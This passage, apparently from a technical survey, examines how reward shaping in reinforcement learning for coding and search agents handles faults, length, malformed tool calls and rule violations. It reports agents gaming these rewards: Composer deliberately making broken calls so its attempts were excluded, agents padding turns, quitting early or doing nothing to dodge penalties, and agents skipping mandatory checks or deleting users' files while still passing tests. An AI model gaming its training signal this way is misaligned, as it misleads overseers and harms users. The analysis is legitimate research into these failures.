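Zeng and colleagues' scheme meets this condition. An invalid tool call ends the attempt immediately and scores −0.2, while a wrong answer scores 0. The invalid attempt's tokens stay in the loss, and the scheme masks only attempts that reach the turn or token limit.

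### Faults the agent did not cause

Excluding an attempt is much safer when the agent can't influence whether it is excluded. If a server loses power, the failure is unrelated to the quality of the agent's work, and a score of 0 would wrongly count it as the agent's failure. Removing the attempt before computing the group's mean avoids this error, though it leaves a smaller group. SWE-Master's container failures are a clear case because they happen at startup, before the agent has done anything.

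Later faults are harder to classify. Pu and colleagues' quarantine rule removes an attempt from the group only when the server classifies the fault as server-caused. Examples include a crashed worker process, damage that spreads from one attempt's environment to another, and a process that the system kills because another attempt used up the memory. A crash caused by the agent scores 0 on AppWorld. In their software-repair runs, a crash, a timeout or a missing patch scores −0.2, lower than a wrong patch.

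The server's attribution can be wrong. If it records a crash that the agent caused as a server fault, the attempt is dropped from the group and the agent avoids a failure, much as Composer did. If it records a server fault as the agent's, the attempt wrongly scores 0. Pu and colleagues consider the second error the conservative one, and they know of no exact way to distinguish agent-caused crashes from server faults when the agent runs arbitrary code inside the environment.

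Even random server faults affect long attempts more often than short ones. If each turn has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a server fault, about 2 per cent of 20-turn attempts and 12 per cent of 130-turn attempts will have one. Scoring these attempts 0 would penalise the agent for working longer. Excluding them avoids that penalty, but the model then learns from fewer of its long attempts.

Pu and colleagues did not record how many attempts they quarantined, so they can't say how much the rule affected their results. They suggest retraining with every quarantined attempt scored as a failure, which would put an upper bound on the effect. Logging the share of attempts quarantined during training would take less compute. If that share rose while the servers and tasks stayed the same, the agent might be learning to cause the faults.

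## Penalties for length and repeated calls

A penalty at the turn limit does little about long attempts that finish in time, so some developers penalize length well before the limit, or penalize repeated work such as running the same search twice. They must decide whether to penalize failed attempts too. If they do, an agent can reduce its penalty by giving up early when it is likely to fail, and it may stop exploring the tasks it could learn most from. If they apply the penalty only to successful attempts, nothing discourages long failures.

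### FrogNano's charge on long successes

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, charge only successes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent in five rounds of 200 updates, each with about 300 new tasks. If the agent completes and solves a task after writing $n$ tokens, its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & n > N \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the amount allowed without penalty, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily any excess is penalized. The count includes reasoning and tool calls but not tool output. An attempt that solves the task but hits a limit scores 0.5, and every failure scores 0.

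Take $N$ = 10,000 and $\alpha$ = 0.2 as an illustration. A success of 20,000 tokens earns 0.86 and one of 40,000 earns 0.72, since each doubling costs 0.14. Now suppose a group of eight has one success and three failures at 10,000 tokens, and one success and three failures at 40,000. After division by the standard deviation, which Kim and colleagues use, the advantages are:

| Attempt | No length penalty | Only successes pay | Every attempt pays |
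|---|---|---|---|
| Short success | +1.73 | +2.07 | +1.95 |
| Long success | +1.73 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| Short failure | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.24 |
| Long failure | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.85 |

Applying the penalty to every attempt barely changes the credit for successes, but the update discourages a long failure about three and a half times as strongly as a short one. The effect is worse when all eight attempts fail. With four short failures and four long ones, the short ones get +1 and the long ones −1 whatever the size of the penalty, so the model learns to fail quickly. If the penalty applies only to successes, that group produces no update.

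The length penalty also has to be compatible with the 0.5 reward for solved attempts that hit a limit. At $\alpha$ = 0.3, a completed solution of more than about 53,000 tokens would receive a lower reward than a solved attempt that hit a limit.

Before applying the length penalty, Kim and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt has the same result. Otherwise, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify slight differences in length among eight successes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same problem as its reason for omitting this division.

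### Length and success in FrogNano's five rounds

The penalty began in round three, because reasoning had been growing longer and making training more expensive. In a comparison of training with and without it, the penalty held down the number of tokens with no noticeable loss of performance. Kim and colleagues also tested the model after each round on SWE-bench Verified, always with the same budget:

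| Model | Tasks solved | Tokens written | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3, penalty added | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In round three the model wrote 19 per cent fewer tokens but took more turns, as one might expect when the penalty applies only to tokens. The new tasks in that round may account for some of the change.

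The penalty favored shorter successful attempts, but by round five the model was writing more on average than before the penalty. By then, Kim and colleagues had also doubled the training budget, from 75 turns and 65,536 tokens of context to 150 turns and about 131,000 tokens, and chosen harder tasks.

### Short attempts at hard tasks

Penalizing length only in successful attempts does not remove the risk that an agent will cut hard tasks short. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a discount factor that gives early turns less credit the longer a successful attempt lasts. In a successful attempt of $T$ turns, the reward for success is multiplied by $\gamma^{T-t}$ at turn $t$. With $\gamma$ = 0.95, the first turn of a 20-turn success gets 38% of that reward, and the first turn of a 40-turn success gets 14%. A failed attempt has no reward for success to discount, although the method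 also discounts rewards for partial progress.

On AppWorld, averaged over three runs, the discount lowered the share of tasks completed at every model size:

| Model | Without discount | With discount |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

At the two smaller sizes, attempts were 9 and 20 per cent shorter with discounting than with ordinary GRPO, and the losses were mainly on medium and hard tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that when every attempt at a task succeeds, the shortest almost always gets the most credit, so the model learns to use fewer turns. That habit can carry over to tasks that need more of them.

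FrogNano avoids this particular effect by discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds. Its logarithmic length penalty can also be much smaller. In the worked example, doubling the length of a success cuts its reward by 14 per cent, whereas going from 20 to 40 turns cuts the discounted credit for the first turn by 64 per cent. Either difference might explain why FrogNano shows no similar loss, but the two schemes have not been compared on the same model.

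Discarding those groups, however, leaves the model with no signal to stay brief on tasks it has mastered. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* that answers to maths problems the model already solved kept getting longer as training continued, with little change in accuracy. Training only on hard problems made this worse. The model uses the same weights for all problems, so updates from hard ones also change its answers to easy ones.

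They then compared two remedies on an 8-billion-parameter search agent. The first was a length penalty that was stronger on easier questions. The second, self-distillation, left the reward unchanged and, on questions where every attempt succeeded, trained the model to stay close to a running average of its earlier weights.

| Training | Correct answers | Turns | Tokens, easy questions | Tokens, hard questions |
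|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.5% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| Length penalty | 22.6% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
| Self-distillation | 30.7% | 5.24 | 2,706 | 4,252 |

Both remedies shortened answers to easy questions by the same amount, but the penalty also shortened answers to hard questions, and accuracy fell by 7 points. The penalty was deliberately lighter on hard questions, yet it still seems to have removed work the agent needed.

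The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a recommendation model that writes queries and does not use tools. Under a fixed length penalty, the model eventually stopped reasoning before it had learned to base its queries on the input without reasoning. A short output may mean that the request was obvious or that the model guessed something popular, and a penalty based only on length is the same in both cases.

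### Long-MDR's charges for specific habits

*Long-MDR* charges for signs of wasted work instead of total length. Another model grades the research agent's answer from 0 to 1, and each of these habits costs 0.10:

| Habit | Who pays | Reason for the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after fewer than three tool calls | Unsuccessful attempts | An agent that finds the answer quickly can stop |
| Using up a turn's token allowance without a tool call or a correct answer | Unsuccessful attempts | A successful agent can reason at length |
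| Repeating stock phrases that suggest stalled reasoning | Unsuccessful attempts | Awkward wording does not reduce the reward for a correct answer |
| Repeating a text search, exactly or nearly | Every attempt | The search wastes resources even if the answer is right |

A fully correct answer also earns a bonus of 0.10 if the harness never had to insert an instruction to use a tool.

The total cannot fall below zero. An attempt that breaks the rules by making several tool calls in one turn scores exactly 0, and the floor is there to keep it from scoring higher than a valid attempt whose penalties would otherwise take it to −0.2. But the floor also cancels the penalties on a completely wrong answer, which scores 0 whether the agent gave up immediately or repeated itself for 75 turns. The three penalties on unsuccessful attempts therefore matter only when the answer earned partial credit. For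 example, an answer graded 0.3, with stalled reasoning and a repeated search, would score 0.1.

The penalty for repeated searches is also flat, so repeats after the first add nothing to it. In one training attempt, the agent made 75 tool calls to find out how many life rings hung beside a hotel pool. It kept returning to the same celebrities and hotels, and it cropped the same picture in exactly the same way at calls 17 and 71. It got the right answer, and the repetition could have lowered its reward by at most 0.10. The duplicate crop added no penalty because only text searches are covered.

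None of the experiments removes a penalty, so they cannot show whether the penalties reduced repetition. The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five, while the turn budget rose from 25 to 75.

### SearchArt's preferred range of turns

*SearchArt* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter search agent from Huawei Cloud, penalises attempts for being too short as well as too long. Each attempt may take up to 100 turns, and its length earns a separate reward:

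| Turns | Reward for length |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | +0.5 |
| 20 to 70 | +1 |
| 75 | +0.5 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1 |

The lower limit of 20 turns is meant to stop the agent from answering before it has gathered enough evidence, and the upper limit of 70 is meant to stop it from searching in loops. Between these limits, the reward does not depend on length, so small differences in length do not affect training.

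The training system multiplies this reward by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the score for the answer, right or wrong. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a correct answer after 5 turns scores $1 - 0.75\lambda$ and a wrong one after 20 turns scores $\lambda$. The wrong answer scores higher if $\lambda$ is above about 0.57. At any positive weight, an agent that has the answer after 5 turns gains $1.75\lambda$ by taking 15 more turns before giving it. The RecGPT report warns of the same problem with target lengths, which a model can reach by repeating itself.

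SearchArt shows no clear sign of such padding. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the median attempt took 20 turns both before and after training. The 90th percentile rose from 81.0 turns to 98.8, even though the length reward is negative above 80. Accuracy rose from 61.0 to 70.1 per cent. The length reward's own effect is unknown because training also included supervised examples and no run left the reward out.

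The SearchArt team added a further penalty for redundant calls after finding that repetitive, low-yield searches had caused many attempts to outgrow the context window. They preferred this to masking every overlong attempt because some of those attempts contained useful work.

### Composer 2's falling price

Cursor wanted Composer 2 to be quick on easy requests and still work for a long time on hard ones. Its length penalty is

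$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool output and final message, plus the numbers of calls and turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ set the curve. The price of a little more work is the slope, $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which starts at 1 and falls as the attempt goes on. With $k$ = 1 and $q$ = 0.5, it has fallen to a tenth by $x$ = 99. As $q$ approaches 1 the penalty becomes logarithmic, much like FrogNano's.

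The *Composer 2 Technical Report* does not make the penalty conditional on success. If failed attempts are also penalized, an agent avoids the most penalty by giving up at the start and little by stopping late, because the penalty grows more slowly as a task goes on.

### Skipped tests and packed turns

Testing a patch takes tokens and turns, so a length penalty might teach an agent to submit without testing, but this incentive is weak under FrogNano's formula. An agent might, for example, run a 500-token test at the end of a 20,000-token attempt that has a 60 per cent chance of success. At the illustrative penalty rate, the test increases the expected reward if it raises that chance by more than about a third of a percentage point.

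FrogNano tested more as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of attempts with at least one verification step rose from 53.4 per cent before training to 94.3 per cent after it. The idea that penalties lead coding agents to skip tests therefore remains a prediction, and it is more plausible where the penalty is large or also applies to failed attempts.

A penalty on turns or calls encourages the agent to do more in each turn. Cursor reports that length penalties led Composer 2 to make several tool calls in parallel, which the company considers more efficient. FrogNano's penalty does not apply to turns, and the model's rate of parallel calls fell to 1.71 per cent. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a version on earlier attempts with more parallel calls, the rate rose to 17.7 per cent and the average solution took 36.6 steps instead of 53.5. This version solved 59.6 per cent of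 tasks, about 2 percentage points less.

Packing would do more harm if an agent put an edit, a test and the submission into one shell command, because the agent would submit before seeing the test result. This too is only a prediction. Cursor saw Composer 2 start using only the terminal and writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and says it occasionally adds rewards to correct such habits. Cursor does not attribute either habit to the length penalty, although moving reasoning into comments would reduce the penalty if reasoning tokens had a higher weight than tool-call tokens.

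A penalty on the length of each response creates the opposite incentive. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) penalises a coding agent's responses of more than 2,048 tokens and applies the penalty only to that turn. An agent could avoid it by spreading the same reasoning over more turns. This has not been shown under this penalty, but in ScienceIDE's run without masking, shorter turns came with more turns per attempt and more attempts that ran out.

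## Penalties for malformed and failed tool calls

A malformed tool call occurs in one turn that a program can identify, whereas length builds up over a whole attempt. A developer can penalize the whole trajectory, only the turn containing the call, or only the tokens of the call and not the reasoning before it.

### Where the charge falls

Suppose one of the two successes at the date-parser task takes ten turns, and the call in its fourth turn lacks a closing bracket. The harness returns an error, the agent repeats the call correctly and the patch passes. Let the penalty be 0.1, and let the algorithm subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. If it adds local penalties after that comparison, the advantages are:

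| Treatment of the bad call | Nine good turns | Reasoning in the bad turn | Malformed call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Charge the whole trajectory | +0.66 | +0.66 | +0.66 |
| Charge the offending turn | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Charge the tokens of the call | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.65 |
| Mask the tokens of the call | +0.75 | +0.75 | No update |

A penalty on the whole trajectory reduces the credit for each good turn as much as for the malformed call, while the local penalties leave the nine good turns alone. With any of these penalties, the update still makes the malformed call more likely. A local penalty would have to exceed 0.75 for this attempt to make the call less likely. Masking the call removes its credit without discouraging it. Cursor's Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when whole attempts were left out. Masking only the call is safer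 because the other turns still count if the attempt fails.

A small penalty applied only to malformed calls can still work over many groups of attempts, because the positive and negative effects of the outcome reward on those calls cancel out, leaving only the penalty. Penalising the whole trajectory works in the same way but adds more noise, since it also penalises the good turns in that attempt until other groups correct the error.

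A flat penalty for any attempt that contains a malformed call also affects long attempts more often. If the agent makes one call per turn and 2 per cent of calls are malformed, about a third of 20-turn attempts and 93 per cent of 130-turn attempts contain at least one malformed call.

KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the video company Kuaishou, gives local penalties as one reason for using PPO, which has a critic. PPO computes a separate advantage for each token by adding up the critic's prediction errors from that token onward, with a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ on an error $l$ tokens ahead. A penalty on a bad call therefore has a reduced effect on earlier tokens and no effect on later ones. The critic also receives the final test results during training, which makes its estimates less noisy.

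KwaiKAT's rules penalise tool calls with missing or wrong parameters and calls written inside the model's reasoning, where the parser may not find them. The penalties apply whether or not the attempt succeeds.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next and Laguna

In training Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen uses a set of rules to check the format of the tool call at every turn, and applies a separate penalty only to the tokens of invalid calls during the update. This is meant to keep the model from learning malformed calls that occur in good attempts. The technical report's main text doesn't give the size of the penalty, so it is unclear whether a malformed call in a successful attempt ends up with a negative advantage or just a smaller positive one.

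Besides applying this penalty, Qwen removed malformed calls from its example trajectories, which it says raised performance and reduced retries. It then varied the format of the calls, because coding tools expect different formats. Training on more formats, with the same amount of data, improved the score on SWE-bench Verified.

In Qwen's own test of format-following across five coding harnesses, Qwen3-Coder-Next averaged 92.7 per cent. Qwen did the format work and the penalised training on separate expert models before combining them, so this score is not evidence that the penalty works. In the same test, GLM-4.7 scored 100 per cent with one harness and 0 per cent with another, so a call that is valid in one harness can be malformed in another. KwaiKAT reports that a model trained in a single harness produces more unreadable calls when the format changes, so it trains in several.

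Poolside describes its penalties in more detail. In the report on its Laguna models, published in May 2026, a series of checks runs in a fixed order on every attempt, and the first failed check sets the reward:

| Check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The attempt contains a malformed call or breaks the chat format | −0.1, applied only to the last turn |
| The agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
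| The attempt times out or reaches the step limit | 0 |
| The verifier tests the result | 1 or 0 |

Separately, if a tool call causes an execution error, the tokens of that step receive −0.05. Poolside applies the format penalty only to the last turn so that it suppresses formatting drift without outweighing the verifier's result.

The minimum number of calls is checked before the verifier runs, so an agent that fixes an easy bug in fewer calls gets −0.1 even if its patch would pass. Poolside set the minimum to stop agents from giving up before checking their work. But an agent that finds no solution can still avoid the penalty by making a few pointless calls, or by continuing until it reaches the limit, which scores 0.

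The −0.05 penalty for a failed call is small compared with the credit for success. When two of eight equally long attempts succeed, an ordinary step in a successful attempt has an advantage of +0.86, and a step with a failed call has +0.81. In a failed attempt, the advantages are −0.29 and −0.34. If all eight attempts score 0, the ordinary steps produce no update, and the model learns only to avoid the calls that returned errors.

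Poolside does not report a comparison of training with and without these penalties. Laguna XS.2's score of 69.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified therefore shows that a model trained this way can do well, but not whether the penalties helped.

### Stopping at the first mistake

Some developers penalize format errors much more harshly. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Agent World Model, which generates simulated applications, each with a database and tools. In training, an agent's attempt ends at its first format violation, with a reward of −1.0. A completed task earns 1.0, a partly completed one 0.1, and any other failure 0.

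Besides using correct call syntax, the agent must write some reasoning in every message, call only tools that exist, and supply arguments that match the tool's specification. It must also list the available tools exactly once, before doing anything else. If the server fails, the attempt ends with 0 instead of −1.0.

With this reward, violations quickly became rare. Without it, the error rate was still above 20 per cent after 50 updates, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40 per cent. The format reward also cut the average time per attempt by about 27 per cent, though some of this probably came from ending bad attempts early. This comparison is one of the few direct tests of a format penalty, and the results support using one, at least for small models on tasks of up to 20 turns.

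A penalty this large can also make an agent avoid useful calls. Suppose another call, if formatted correctly, would raise the chance of success from 30 to 40 per cent. If a violation scores −1.0, the call is worth making only when the chance of a formatting mistake is below about 7 per cent. If a violation scored 0, the limit would be 25 per cent.

Wang and colleagues point to a different side effect. Their rules always encourage tool use and penalise refusals, which they think explains a weakness on a test of whether a model calls tools that don't fit the request. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on that test fell from 76.4 to 70.8 per cent, although its overall score on the same benchmark rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The evidence is limited, because the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models' scores on that test barely changed.

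Song, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReasoner*, cancel the reward instead of ending the attempt. Their agents answer visual puzzles with tools for cropping, drawing and path-finding, and the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(\lambda_{\text{tool}} R_{\text{tool}} + \lambda_{\text{acc}} R_{\text{acc}})$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if every turn has the right format and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is based on grades from 0 to 4 for each call's structure, tool name, parameter names and parameter values. A format error in any turn reduces the total to 0, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one with well-formed calls.

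If the same rule applied to a reward of 1 or 0 in the ten-turn example, the successful run would score 0, leaving only one success in the group. All ten of its turns would get −0.125, whereas a penalty on only the bad turn would leave the nine good turns at +0.75.

A rule like this works best if the model already gets the format right most of the time. The AdaReasoner experiments offer some support, though the paper reports no comparison without the format rule. On a spatial-planning test, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.1 per cent with reinforcement learning alone and 94.7 per cent when it learned from example trajectories before reinforcement learning. But on one set of questions about screenshots, reinforcement learning alone did better, scoring 89.6 per cent against 85.5.

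Strict rules become harder to satisfy as tasks get longer. At the same 2 per cent rate of malformed calls, stopping at the first one would end 87 per cent of 100-turn attempts early.

### Arctic-SWE's 160-task test

The most detailed evidence on format comes from the *Arctic-SWE* project. Liu and colleagues tested whether they could train a model to master a small set of tasks and keep solving them. They chose 160 repair tasks that their 4-billion-parameter model had solved at least once in four tries, then trained it on them for many passes, or epochs. Each update used 32 tasks with five attempts per task.

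The experiment began with a public recipe for Prime-RL, an open-source training system. When the model wrote a malformed turn, the harness could return a hint and let the attempt continue. If the attempt then succeeded, the malformed turn also received the full reward. The success rate rose to about 70 per cent, but training collapsed by epoch 11.

Liu and colleagues then required an explicit submission. They immediately ended any attempt that had an invalid format, made a duplicate call or exhausted its budget, and gave it a reward of 0. The success rate rose to a plateau of 74.5 per cent but began to collapse at epoch 42, again with format problems.

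The remaining gap was in the parser, the program that turns the model's text into a tool call. Many parsers silently repair mistakes, so a check on the parsed call can miss them. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 malformed turns and ran them through public training systems. Prime-RL still executed a call for 8 of them, and slime and miles did so for 10. In one test, a call contained the same parameter twice, first with a command to list files and then with one to delete a folder. Every public parser that could read this format kept the second value, so the folder was deleted.

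The rule that gave 0 for invalid formats still let 6 of the 13 through. Liu and colleagues therefore added a check on the model's raw output, which rejected all 13. With this check, training never collapsed, and the success rate stayed around 80 per cent, with a peak of 87.3.

They also fixed problems in the training system itself. It was asynchronous, meaning that some copies of the model kept generating attempts while another copy was being updated. The fixes made the copies' arithmetic agree more closely and rebuilt stored intermediate results after each update. They also spread the work more evenly, so that fewer attempts came from outdated versions of the model. Liu and colleagues then reran the earlier settings:

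| Reward rule | Before the system fixes | With the system fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired turns keep full credit | About 70%, collapse by epoch 11 | Collapse |
| 0 for an invalid attempt | 74.5%, collapse from epoch 42 | Collapse |
| 0 for an invalid attempt, with the raw output checked | Around 80%, peak of 87.3%, no collapse | 93.0% over epochs 100–150, 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

The fixes alone didn't prevent collapse, since both looser reward rules failed again with the fixes in place. The raw check prevented collapse even on the old system, and the fixes account for the rise from around 80 per cent to more than 93. However, Liu and colleagues also mention a rerun with the raw check and the fixes that stayed below 60 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 95.8 per cent they report for the same recipe.

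They use a simple model to explain why a success rate can level off early. If training masters unsolved tasks at a rate $g$ and loses mastered ones at a rate $d$, the share of mastered tasks settles at

$$\frac{g}{g+d}$$

A plateau of 80 per cent would mean the model loses mastered tasks a quarter as fast as it masters unsolved ones. At 95.8 per cent, it would lose them about one twenty-third as fast as it masters new ones.

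The effect of the raw check is easier to isolate than that of the first change, which also introduced rules on duplicates, budgets and submission. Most comparisons rest on a single run. Unpenalized repairs don't always cause a lasting collapse, since the public SkyRL recipe also allowed them and recovered from its sharp drop. They may do more damage when training also uses outdated attempts, which SkyRL avoids by pausing training while it generates new ones.

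Arctic-SWE ends a training attempt at the first malformed turn, so the agent gets no practice at recovering from its own format errors. In evaluation, the harness returns an explanation of the error and lets the agent continue.

### Valid calls that return errors

A malformed call doesn't test the code, but a valid call that fails can be very informative. At the start of the date-parser task, a good agent might reproduce the bug by running the parser on 29 February, and that command should fail. The search program grep also exits with an error status when it finds no match, even though the agent may have needed to learn that a function is never used.

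Qwen's penalty covers only format, and KwaiKAT's covers missing or wrong parameters. Poolside also penalizes execution errors, but it is unclear from its description whether a failing test counts as one. If it does, running a test that always fails increases the expected reward only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

The penalty can be much larger in a system that normalises it separately from the rest of the reward. In *CodeDance*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images by writing and running code. A turn whose code fails gets −0.5, and each earlier turn gets a fifth of the penalty on the turn after it, so the turn before the failure gets −0.1 and the one before that −0.02. The algorithm subtracts the average of these values across the batch, divides by their standard deviation, and adds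 the result to the advantage from the rest of the reward.

Suppose every attempt in the batch takes ten turns and its code fails only in the fourth. After normalisation, the failed turn gets an advantage of −2.94, the turn before it −0.25 and the six turns after it +0.42 each. If the attempt succeeds and gets the usual +1.73, the failed turn totals −1.21, so the update still discourages it. As with other separately normalised penalties, the original size of the penalty cancels out, and rarer failures get an even larger negative advantage.

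This reverses the credit for a failed call in a successful attempt, which a small penalty like Poolside's cannot do. It would also strongly discourage a deliberate test that failed as expected. Song, Li and colleagues say the turn-level penalty helped keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform during training. It could do little to improve the calls themselves, because 96 per cent succeeded before reinforcement learning, and rewards for correct answers and format alone raised this to 97 per cent.

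Rewarding successful calls has problems of its own. Song, Li and colleagues found that it led to needless calls on easy questions. They therefore multiply the share of successful calls by

$$d = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(0.5-\mu)}} - 0.2$$

where $\mu$ is the group's accuracy. This factor is 0.68 when every attempt fails and −0.08 when every attempt succeeds. Above an accuracy of about 85 per cent it is negative, so a failed call slightly increases this part of the reward by lowering the share of successful calls. The separate charge for failed code pushes the other way.

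Some errors aren't the agent's fault. KwaiKAT found that about 16 per cent of early attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs commands. In the worst cases, one fault left the next 40 or so steps with empty output. Repairs reduced the error rate to below 2 per cent and made training collapses about ten times rarer. Penalising every failed command would have punished the agent for these faults.

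KwaiKAT also adds missing dependencies, temporary command failures and cut-off output to some of its training examples, so that the model learns to keep diagnosing a problem after an error. Penalizing every error during reinforcement learning would work against this.

Judging which failed calls were useful can be expensive. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a grader compares attempts at the same task and can prefer one passing solution to another because of how the agent worked. Xiaomi spent about $330,000 on grading, or 12.7 per cent of the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. It combines the grader with a penalty mechanism and a mask on individual tokens. The mask could in principle remove a bad call from the loss and keep the rest of the attempt.

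### Correcting a turn in words

A numeric penalty makes a bad call less likely but doesn't show the model what to write instead. As an alternative, Cursor describes training Composer 2.5, a later version of its coding model, with written feedback aimed at the faulty turn.

One way to train on such feedback is to compare the model's predictions with and without a correction. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. The trainer inserts a short note before that turn, listing the available tools, and calculates the model's next-token probabilities with the note in place. It then trains the model, on that turn only, to give similar probabilities without the note. This makes the invalid name less likely and a suitable replacement more likely, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The other turns keep the credit they earned from the final result.

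This works only if the note is correct and the model can already act on it. If the model calls a tool that isn't available, a program can write the note from the harness's list of tools. If a command returns an error, someone or something must first decide whether running it was a mistake, as with a numeric penalty.

KwaiKAT uses written hints earlier, when it prepares example trajectories. On tasks the model had never solved, hints about what to inspect or verify raised the success rate to roughly 20 per cent. Users won't supply such hints, so KwaiKAT keeps the working patch and regenerates the attempt from the original task without the hint.

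## Penalties for forbidden actions, and the retreat into inaction

A forbidden action can help an agent succeed, whereas a malformed call usually hinders it. A customer-service agent that skips the identity check reaches the refund sooner, and the database still ends up in the state the verifier checks for. *CXBench* (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Of 840 runs, 69.29 per cent reached the right outcome, but only 13.81 per cent also met the process requirements, such as giving the customer a mandatory notice. About four in five successful runs broke at least one requirement.

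Destructive commands are a similar problem for coding agents. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most often, the model tried to point the variable for the user's home directory at a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. The repaired code could still pass hidden tests after such an accident.

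The simplest way to discourage a forbidden action is to subtract from the reward when the agent takes it. *SENTINEL* (July 2026), which trains an agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks, subtracts 0.5 if the agent makes a state-changing call without completing the required authentication. Li and Shi's *RLVP*, published the same month, examines when such penalties work and when they teach an agent to stop acting.

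### Checking each action against rules

Li and Shi argue that environments detect bad moves more reliably than progress. A log shows whether an agent read a file before overwriting it, or phoned a customer outside business hours. It is much harder to tell whether an edit has brought a bug closer to being fixed, at least until the tests pass. They therefore recommend using automatic checks mainly for penalties.

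In this method, a rule engine, an ordinary program, checks each action against what the agent has already done. The tokens that produced the action receive a penalty if it breaks a rule and a credit if it meets a requirement, such as completing authentication before opening an account. The attempt as a whole still receives a reward based on the verifier's verdict. The penalties and credits can produce a training update even when every attempt fails.

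Developers may not need to write rules for every tool. On a set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced their hand-written rules with three general ones that used only the environment's error codes and a label for whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes the work. Training was almost as efficient as before.

The deleted home directories show why the check has to cover an action's effect as well as its wording. A command to delete whatever the home variable points to is harmless if that is a temporary folder but disastrous otherwise. A rule engine cannot distinguish the two cases from the command alone, so it would have to look up the variable's value before the command runs.

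Li and Shi give four rules for designing the penalty:

1. Penalise violations that a program can verify and that success does not depend on.
2. Keep the outcome reward.
3. Pair the penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes produces the compliant action, and choose a target it cannot game.

The case for adding a penalty at all rests on a comparison with outcome-only training, which in their experiments left violations in nearly every attempt. The most realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The averages over five runs were:

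| | Outcome reward only | With the process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The penalised agent broke far fewer rules without becoming less active. But it failed about nine tasks in ten under either reward, so its success rate had little room to fall. Li and Shi treat the two success rates as equal, although the penalised agent's is a fifth lower. A stronger agent might gain more from breaking the rules and be harder to dissuade. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a highly capable model.

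Their software-repair experiment has the same limitation. An 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially no bugs under either reward. Under the outcome reward alone, it averaged about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With the process reward, that number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Part of the increase is unsurprising, because the process reward directly rewarded running tests and making edits. The fall in untested edits and repeated failed commands is better evidence that the agent had learned more careful habits. These habits did not lead to any extra repairs.

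### Why a penalty alone teaches an agent to do nothing

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and commits $k$ violations on average, each costing $\lambda$. If success earns 1, then

$$\text{value of trying} = p - \lambda k \qquad\qquad \text{value of doing nothing} = 0$$

Without an outcome reward, attempting the task has an expected value of $-\lambda k$, so an agent that cannot avoid every violation does best by never starting. With an outcome reward, trying is worthwhile only when the success rate $p$ exceeds the expected penalty $\lambda k$. At the outcome-only averages on TerminalBench, 12.2 per cent success and 3.71 violations, any penalty above about 0.033 per violation makes doing nothing better. The agent could instead learn to work without violations, but this may require a sequence of actions it rarely tries, whereas stopping takes only one action.

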